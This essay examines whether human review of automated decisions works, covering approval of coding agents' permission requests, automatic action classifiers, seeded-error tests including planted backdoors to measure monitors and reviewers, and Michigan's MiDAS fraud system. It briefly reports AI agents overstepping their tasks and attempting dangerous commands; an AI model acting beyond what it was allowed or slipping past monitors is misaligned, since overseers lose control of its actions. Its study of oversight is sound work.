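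Anthropic tested what users do when a dangerous permission request arrives, since a high share of harmless requests does not show this. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a special environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers refused it, a correction rate of 13.6 percent.

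The testers' success rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. If they had read every request but could not recognize danger, the rate should have stayed roughly level. The decline suggests that many stopped reading, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. Clicking without reading is policy-practice decoupling if the policy is that a person reviews each action. The software requires only a click, however, and every tester met that requirement.

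Developers may be more careful with their own projects, where they have something to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment to explain why it was replacing these requests with an automatic check. But surveys by independent researchers also suggest that many developers don't read the requests closely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48 percent said they read them carefully, 34 percent skimmed and 21 percent approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

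General carelessness does not explain well why developers approve agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 105 of them carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70 percent) than those who did not (43 percent). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more problems. Telling developers about the risks is therefore unlikely to be enough to make them review actions closely.

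At the start of a session, testers missed about five of every six dangerous commands, and inattention may not explain all of these failures. Some testers may have read the command without understanding what it would do. That would be means-ends decoupling, because the user carries out the review but it offers no protection.

Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents and 3 percent of its permission requests, which is one sign that understanding matters. The two rates do not measure the same thing, because users may reject a plan when they prefer a different design. But users who reject this many plans are not agreeing to everything out of habit.

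Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested the effect of information more directly. They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own, and the problem became clear only in light of what the agent had done earlier. The volunteers saw one of four versions:

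| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

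The added facts reduced unsafe approvals from 55 to 33 percent, so many volunteers who saw only the short description probably lacked the information to judge the action. Unsafe approvals fell further, to 24 percent, when the same facts were reorganized, but with 20 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

People outside the software industry also did much better than Anthropic's testers when they could understand the requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 participants approved or denied 18 actions, each described in plain words, by a simulated assistant that handled email and travel. Seven actions went beyond the task, and participants blocked 59.6 percent of these while allowing 94 percent of the necessary ones. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants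 allowed and many people would welcome. Without that action, the blocking rate rises to about 68 percent.

The two experiments differ in more than plain wording. Yan's participants answered only 18 requests and should have refused more than a third of them, so they had good reason to stay alert. A developer may approve hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one appears. The most likely explanation for the 97 percent is therefore that most requests are harmless and that users miss most of the dangerous ones, partly because the request contains too little information and increasingly because they have stopped reading.

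### From approving each action to watching and interrupting

Experienced users often stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who signed up for Claude Code after September 19, 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions.

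Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, since someone who approves every step can refuse an action and seldom needs to interrupt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, pointing out that experienced users grant much more freedom but do not intervene much more often. The figures fit either view, because a developer who watches closely and sees no problem leaves the same record as one who isn't watching.

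Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 percent of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. They mostly intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, chosen a poor approach or changed too much. About a third stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

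Watching an agent and interrupting it when necessary suits mistakes that develop over several minutes, such as rewriting the wrong part of a program. A developer can see where the work is heading more easily by watching it than by reviewing isolated commands. But a deletion may finish before anyone can react, so interruption is a poor replacement for approval when an action is hard to undo. Such actions seem to be rare. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of agents' actions through its public API were irreversible, although it relied on its own model to classify each action. If agents asked permission only for these, users would have far fewer requests to read.

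Developers can review reversible changes afterward. Version control, which stores earlier copies of a project, lets them compare the files and restore what they need. This is still human review, but it misses actions that leave no trace in the code, such as reading a password file. Only 20 percent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions.

Anthropic has since moved further from human approval. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans have used "auto mode" by default, in which a second AI model checks risky actions and blocks those it considers dangerous. Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that users often have to choose between frequent manual requests and automatic review that they can neither see into nor control.

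In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6 percent. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the check caught 83 percent. Anthropic acknowledged then that auto mode was arguably a step backward for someone who carefully approved every action, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to systems in use.

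Auto mode openly drops human review of each action, so it does not create a gap between policy and practice. It may also improve the reviews that remain. In OpenAI's sample, the automatic reviewer denied seven requests, and the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and asked the user in three. A developer is more likely to read three requests carefully than 720. The improvement depends on the automatic reviewer catching the dangerous actions, because the user never hears about the ones it approves.

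### Does checking the work mean doing it again?

Human review may be flawed even when the user has plenty of time and information. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that human review of general-purpose AI is often incoherent as a way to combine safety with saved time. They write about policing, where forces hope to use language models to summarize evidence and draft reports.

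The argument compares language models with older, narrower systems, such as software that produces a risk score. The reviewer of a risk score does not have to repeat the calculation. Researchers have measured how often the score is wrong, and the reviewer adds knowledge of the particular case. A language model, by contrast, writes the analysis that the reviewer would otherwise write. To find an error in it, the reviewer has to either know the right analysis already, which makes the model unnecessary, or work it out independently, which repeats the job. If this argument is right, an organization can save the promised time only by checking less.

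Suppose a model condenses 100 witness statements into two pages. A detective can quickly read the summary and correct a clumsy sentence, but has to go back to the statements to discover that it left out an alibi. Reading only the summary saves the force time but gives little protection against such omissions. The detective could get that protection by reading all 100 statements, but this would take up most of the time saved.

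In a survey of developers by Wu and colleagues, 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write, yet 83 percent said agents had reduced their workload. Either they were checking the agents' code less than they would check their own, or they had found ways to check it that took less time than writing it.

The best reply to Relins and Birks is that such ways exist. Writing a function that sorts records correctly can take an hour, while running tests on its output can take a few seconds. Deciding on a permission request is also a narrower task than judging whether the work is right. A developer can refuse a command that would delete a customer database without knowing which command would have been better. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve several sensitive kinds of action without close review, perhaps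 because a diff gives them something concrete to check.

However, quick checks cover only what they test. Relins and Birks cite research in which code that passed automated tests was often unfit for use. A team that treats a passed test as proof of good code could carry out its review faithfully and still release faulty software, which would be means-ends decoupling. No quick test can show whether a summary of witness statements leaves something out.

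Their argument is therefore strong for summaries and open-ended analysis, but it doesn't hold for everything general-purpose AI does. The time an agent saves depends on how long an adequate check takes. If a task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand and 10 minutes to check, the agent saves 50 minutes. If the developer needs 55 minutes to understand the code well enough to trust it, the agent saves 5 minutes, and a manager who expects 50 is in effect asking for a superficial review.

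The benefits office has both kinds of check. A caseworker who suspects that the income in a file belongs to someone else with the same name can find out with one phone call, without reassessing the application. But the caseworker would have to work through a complicated eligibility rule from the beginning to catch that the software had misapplied it.

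## How to find out which gap a human review has

An organization usually knows how often its reviewers change an automated decision, because the software records each change. It seldom knows how many of the unchanged decisions were wrong. Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* reports that people later overrode only 2 percent of 1.4 million automated disability ratings for American veterans, although the software had set benefits well above what a human rater would have approved. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. As with the override rate in Poland, neither figure is enough to tell whether the review works.

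### The same 100 overrides, with 10 errors left or 2,060

Take a system that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as granting or refusing a benefit. Changing a wrong decision then always makes it right, and changing a right one always makes it wrong. Let *e* be the share of automated decisions that are wrong. Let *s* be the correction rate, the share of those wrong decisions that reviewers put right, and let *f* be the false override rate, the share of right decisions that they change to wrong ones. As shares of all decisions:

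override rate = *es* + (1 − *e*)*f*

errors after review = *e*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose reviewers change 100 out of 10,000 decisions, an override rate of 1 percent. That could happen in very different offices:

| | Accurate software, good review | Poor software, weak review | Poor software, random overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors corrected | 95 | 80 | 20 |
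| Right decisions spoiled | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| Correction rate | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| False override rate | 0.05% | 0.25% | 1% |
| Errors after review | 10 | 1,940 | 2,060 |

In the last column, the reviewers overturn 100 decisions without looking at them. A fifth of all decisions are wrong, so they correct about 20 errors and replace about 80 correct decisions with wrong ones, which is worse than no review.

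An organization can learn whether a review reduces errors by examining only the decisions that reviewers changed. From the 100 changed decisions in each of the three offices, it would find 90 fewer errors, 60 fewer and 60 more. To find the 1,920 errors that the reviewers in the middle column missed, it would also have to examine unchanged decisions.

Better software makes it harder for a reviewer to be useful, and an upgrade could turn a helpful reviewer into a harmful one even if she works as before. Suppose she corrects 60 percent of errors and wrongly changes 1 percent of correct decisions. If the software makes 2,000 errors in 10,000 decisions, she corrects 1,200 and adds 80. If it makes only 100, she corrects 60 and adds 99, so her review leaves more errors than it found.

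### One correction rate with two causes

A correction rate of 4 percent is poor, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers failed to check or checked to little effect. Let *s* be the overall correction rate, *p* the share of cases that they review as the policy describes, and *s*₁ the correction rate in those cases. If reviewers correct nothing when they sign without reviewing, then *s* = *p* × *s*₁.

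An office's overall correction rate doesn't show which gap it has. An office that properly reviews 5 percent of its cases and corrects 80 percent of the errors in them has policy-practice decoupling. One that properly reviews every case but corrects 4 percent of the errors has means-ends decoupling. One that properly reviews 20 percent of its cases and corrects 20 percent of the errors in them has both. All three have an overall correction rate of 4 percent.

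The formula assumes that errors are as common in the reviewed cases as in the rest. But experienced reviewers may know which files are likely to contain errors. If the 5 percent they read contain half of all the errors, and they correct 80 percent of those, the correction rate is 40 percent. Strictly, *p* should be the share of wrong decisions that get a proper review.

An investigator can measure *s* with a seeded-error test, which plants known errors among the cases under review. If reviewers catch 4 out of 100, the correction rate is about 4 percent, though with a sample this small anything from 1 to 10 percent is plausible. All three offices would produce that result, so the investigator needs a second sample with planted errors and has to make sure that reviewers check every case in it as the policy says. The office that normally skips its checks would then catch about 80 out of 100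 errors, while the office that always checks would still catch about 4.

The organization has to use ordinary reviewers and ordinary files for this full review. If it brings in its best experts, or lets reviewers phone applicants when the policy doesn't include phone calls, it measures a different policy.

### Did anybody check?

The full review measures what checking can achieve. The system's logs are the obvious first place to look for evidence of how often reviewers check in practice on a normal day. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS from October 2013 to August 2015 to detect benefit fraud and decide who had committed it. Each case moved through stages such as "opened" and "determination issued." According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, "batch" beside a stage meant the software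 had moved the case forward, and an employee's name meant a person had.

Employees' memories could conflict with these entries. For one claimant, Hyon Pak, an employee entered his old questionnaire answers and opened the investigation. About four hours later, "batch" changed its status from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed." An agency employee nevertheless swore that she had decided the case, and another testified that she saw no evidence of an automated decision.

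An employee's name in the log is weak evidence of a review. Michigan's staff could decide cases with the same "logic trees," or fixed if-then rules, that the software used, and the log recorded the name of anyone who clicked through them. A log of edits also doesn't show when a careful reviewer agrees with the software and changes nothing. If the agency had logged which files people opened, staff who knew about it could have opened each file without reading it.

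Caseloads limit how much reviewers can check, as the seconds per claim did at Cigna. Charette reports that the Michigan agency wanted MiDAS to help it eliminate more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff, and that the number of people suspected of fraud then grew fivefold. If the remaining two-thirds had investigated five times as many suspects, each employee would have had about seven and a half times as many as before. A manageable caseload is much weaker evidence that reviewers do check, and the average can look manageable even when one branch is overloaded.

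Observation can show what logs and caseloads do not. EDPS recounts that when an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. Override statistics would not have revealed this, and an inspector in the passenger seat would probably not have seen it either, since people behave better when watched. Unannounced visits reduce this problem. Examining finished cases avoids it, as the U.S. Department of Labor did in Michigan. The department found that the software had decided most of the fraud cases in the department's review because the claimant had not returned a questionnaire.

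Written reasons are useful evidence when they could only apply to one case. Michigan's fraud notices told people, "Your actions indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information," a sentence that software can print on any letter, but did not explain why the agency thought they had done so on purpose. A language model can now write reasons that mention details from the file, so an auditor would do better to pick a few decisions and ask the reviewer to explain them in person.

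An investigator also has to check whether reviewers can change the result, because a power written in the rules may not exist in practice. EDPS reports that some local managers in Poland discouraged or prohibited changes that the national rules allowed. In the United Kingdom in 2020, the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40 percent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, so even good advice might have changed nothing. The best evidence that reviewers can change results is a series of overrides that managers let stand without penalizing the reviewers who made them.

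### Did the checking correct errors?

Seeded-error tests are well established at airports. In threat image projection, software inserts realistic fake threats into the X-ray images that screeners examine, at unpredictable intervals, and immediately tells the screeners whether they caught them. American medical laboratories must also analyze samples whose known results are withheld from them, alongside real patients' samples.

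*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for AI developers, whose agents now do work that people review only in part. The company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and count how many get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. The total matters most to the public, but the company also has to record where each flaw got through. Suppose the monitors flag 90 of 100 planted flaws for human reviewers, who recognize 81. The reviewers are responsible for only 9 of the 19 flaws that got through, because the monitors never sent them the other 10.

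The test should include correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible AI in its field, investigation using public sources. The only directly relevant evidence it found was a test with a sample of ten. Experts in that test accepted deliberately deceptive reports about cyber threats as often as authentic ones. In the model, this means *s* equals *f*, as it would if overrides were random.

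The choice of errors also affects the result. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) examined people who check matches proposed by face recognition software. At stricter settings, the software made fewer false matches, but reviewers found the remaining ones harder to recognize, presumably because the faces looked more alike. Suppose a lenient setting produces 100 false matches and reviewers catch 60, while a strict one produces 10 and they catch 2. The correction rate falls from 60 to 20 percent, but only 8 false matches get through instead of 40. A manager who judged the reviewers by their correction rate alone would go back to the lenient setting, even though it lets more false matches through.

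Whoever designs the test can rig it by planting errors that nobody could miss. Reviewers can also warn one another or learn what planted cases look like. A test in the first week may also overstate how well they catch errors. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people who had come to rely on a system's direct answers became less able to notice even obvious mistakes, and he recommends testing whether people can detect failures after repeated exposure. Outsiders should therefore choose the errors and repeat the test without notice. They also have to remove the planted cases before a letter goes out to a real applicant.

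In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault produced something close to a seeded-error test. Workers on a child welfare hotline decide which calls to send for investigation, and since August 2016 a program has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 to help. If it rates a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, they need a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The fault replaced some of the families' data with zeros, so some of the scores shown to workers were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed approval to override it.

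Nobody had planned this test, so nobody could prepare for it. Unlike the careful caseworkers in the benefits office, the workers also had information besides the software's output. They had heard the call and could look at the family's records themselves. But most of the displayed scores were close to the recalculated ones, and a recalculated score can also misjudge a family. The study therefore shows that the workers could resist the software's mistakes, but it doesn't give a correction rate for decisions about children.

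In a blind second review, another person decides the same case without knowing what the software or the first reviewer decided. EDPS contrasts this parallel arrangement with a sequential one, in which the second person sees the first decision and may defer to it. For example, a panel with access to the applicants' real circumstances might examine 1,000 random decisions and find that the software got 200 wrong, that reviewers corrected 8 of these, and that reviewers changed 2 of the 800 right decisions to wrong ones. This gives all three numbers in the model, including the correction rate of 4 percent, without the need to plant errors.

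The panel needs better information than the reviewers had. If it sees only the same files, it will miss the same outdated addresses and report high agreement with the reviewers. Disagreement does not show which side was right either.

The sample also has to be random, or the investigator has to correct for how it was drawn. EDPS suggests scrutinizing high-risk cases more closely, which is a sensible way to protect people but makes errors look more common than they are. It also warns that sampling after the fact may come too late to prevent harm and does nothing for people whose cases were not selected.

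The most demanding test is to assign cases at random to review or no review, as Sele and Chugunova's online experiment did in a simple form. In a benefits office, this would mean sending out some refusals unchecked, so the manager might prefer to compare the present review with a fuller one.

A randomized trial can also miss a small effect. With 5,000 cases in each group, the weak review in the table would reduce the error rate from 20 percent to 19.4 percent. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.8 points, so the trial would probably miss the improvement. An auditor who examined the 100 overrides would see that reviewers had corrected 80 errors and made 20 correct decisions wrong.

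Random assignment is worth the trouble when the goal is an outcome beyond the decision, such as reducing crime and missed court dates in Dane County. It can also detect a reviewer's influence when there is no override, as with a Polish caseworker's choice of answers, provided that the comparison group has no reviewer at that stage.

### Michigan's two reversal rates

Michigan appears to offer a real comparison between automated decisions with and without human review. After lawsuits and a federal investigation, the state's unemployment agency reexamined its fraud findings from the MiDAS period and published the final results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency reversed 85 percent of the findings in the 40,195 cases the software had resolved by itself, and 44 percent in the 22,589 cases the software had started and then referred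 to an investigator. The totals exclude 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals.

Some sources give a higher figure, 93 percent, from an early stage of the reexamination, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in December 2016. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* gives the underlying count, 20,965 reversals in 22,427 cases. The University of Michigan (2024) still described 93 percent as the system's error rate in an explainer on the $20 million settlement that some of the accused later won. For all the cases the software resolved alone, 85 percent is the better figure.

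Investigators may or may not have cut the error rate in half, because the 22,589 cases include only people whom the agency penalized for fraud and omit anyone an investigator had cleared. If 85 percent of the accusations in this group had also been wrong at the start, investigators would have had to clear about 86 percent of the innocent people to bring the rate down to 44 percent, assuming that they cleared nobody who was guilty. If only 44 percent had been wrong at the start, they need not have corrected any. The two reversal rates are not enough to determine the starting rate, because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random.

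The groups probably differed. The software found people guilty by default if they did not answer its questionnaire within 10 or 14 days. Many never saw it, because the agency sent it to old addresses or posted it in an online account with only a generic email as notice. The reexamination later overturned every finding that rested on a missing answer. Suppose 73 percent of the software's cases were such defaults and none of the investigators' were. If the agency reversed 44 percent of the remaining cases in both groups, the software's overall reversal rate would be 85 percent. The real difference in defaults was probably smaller, since some cases that staff handled also began with an unanswered questionnaire, but it could still account for much of the gap.

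The line between the groups is also uncertain. By the agency's final count, the software had resolved 64 percent of the cases. The agency had earlier estimated that only about 14.8 percent might have resulted from "auto-adjudication" as people suing the state used the term. An employee handling a case might have investigated it, applied the software's rules to it, or merely typed in an answer that had arrived by mail.

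An interim report on the cases with staff involvement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), is more informative because it gives reasons for the reversals. By May 2017 the agency had reexamined 14,454 of these cases and reversed 6,872:

| Reason for reversal | Share |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% |
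| The claimant supplied new information | 15% |
| Information arrived after the original decision | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| An appeals body returned the case | 0.5% |

If an employer reported only a quarterly total, the software divided it equally among the 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 in every week, including the eight weeks of unemployment. If they had drawn benefits in those eight weeks, they would seem to have hidden wages. The Department of Labor later disallowed averaged wages as proof that someone had worked while claiming benefits.

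An investigator who followed the averaging rule would have confirmed the false accusation. In another 22.5 percent of reversals, the deciding information was new or had arrived late. Most of these reversals suggest means-ends decoupling, because checking the file against the agency's rules would not have prevented them. An alert investigator could still have noticed oddities such as those in the agency's notice to one claimant, Khadija Cole, which listed wages of exactly $733.45 for each of 13 weeks. Cole cited this as evidence of averaging.

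A reversal also does not prove that the person had received the right benefits. The agency reversed the averaging cases unless an employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often reluctant to do. It said that in most reversals the person had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. The agency was also reexamining its own decisions, under a legal settlement and with full knowledge of what it had originally decided.

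In the cases the software decided alone, there was no human decision to evaluate. The same federal court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* quotes a Labor Department official, who wrote in September 2015 that fraud findings require a complete investigation and that an automated system may not make them. The agency's director replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. If the official was right, the agency had followed its own design but failed to carry out the federal policy. A contractor had recommended automation partly to overcome employees' reluctance to accuse people of fraud.

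### Matching the remedy to the gap

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's later changes addressed both problems. From August 2015, trained staff had to review every potential fraud case, which restored the missing practice. The agency says it also required wage records that it could tie to particular weeks and began sending fraud findings by mail as well as email. Without better wage records, the trained staff could have kept confirming false accusations.

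The three offices with a correction rate of 4 percent show what happens when a manager chooses the wrong remedy. Suppose each has 2,000 errors, of which reviewers now correct 80, and that better information or a better procedure could raise *s*₁ to 80 percent where it is lower. Leaving false overrides aside, the number of errors corrected would be:

| Office | Now | If staff review every case | If proper reviews work better | With both changes |
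|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews 5%, corrects 80% of errors there | 80 | 1,600 | 80 | 1,600 |
| Reviews 100%, corrects 4% of errors there | 80 | 80 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Reviews 20%, corrects 20% of errors there | 80 | 400 | 320 | 1,600 |

In the first office, the manager has to find out why people skip the check. Sometimes they need more time or a shorter queue, and sometimes their instructions conflict, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019. EDPS reports that many employees processed the notices without proper review because management's targets put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. Ordering employees to check more carefully would have done little while those targets stood. If reviewers have time but trust the software too much, training that includes examples of its failures may help.

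In the second office, reviewers need information that the software does not have. Explaining the software's reasoning may not be enough and can do harm. EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians made less accurate choices when they saw wrong treatment recommendations with simple explanations. The manager can test each idea on a sample with planted errors before introducing it everywhere.

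Repairing the software may also be cheaper. Wage averaging accounted for about 4,950 of the 6,872 reversals in Michigan's interim report, so removing that formula could have prevented more false findings than a large team of investigators. According to the court record, an agency lawyer had advised against using the decision trees for fraud, and nobody heeded him. Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the state has since adopted an AI system for reading food aid cases. The state could plant known errors in those cases now, before it has years of decisions to reexamine.

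If neither better information nor better software is available, the manager of the second office should consider dropping the review. At 10 minutes per file, checking 10,000 decisions takes about 1,670 hours. That is roughly one hour per correction if reviewers correct 1,600 errors, and 21 hours if they correct 80. The caseworkers might help more people by spending that time on appeals. But the review may have another purpose, such as giving applicants a hearing, and the manager would need to check how well it serves that purpose before dropping it.

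The third office has both gaps and needs both changes. It makes sense to improve the procedure on a small sample first, because paying for a full review of every case with the current procedure would lead to only 320 more corrections.

A review has neither gap if people carry it out as the policy describes and it corrects most of the software's errors without adding many. The office with accurate software and 10 remaining errors is an example, even though its override rate is only 1 percent. If the purpose is to reduce discrimination, the manager also has to calculate *s* and *f* separately for each group of applicants. If the software makes almost no errors, ordinary cases will contain too few to measure, so she will have to plant some errors.
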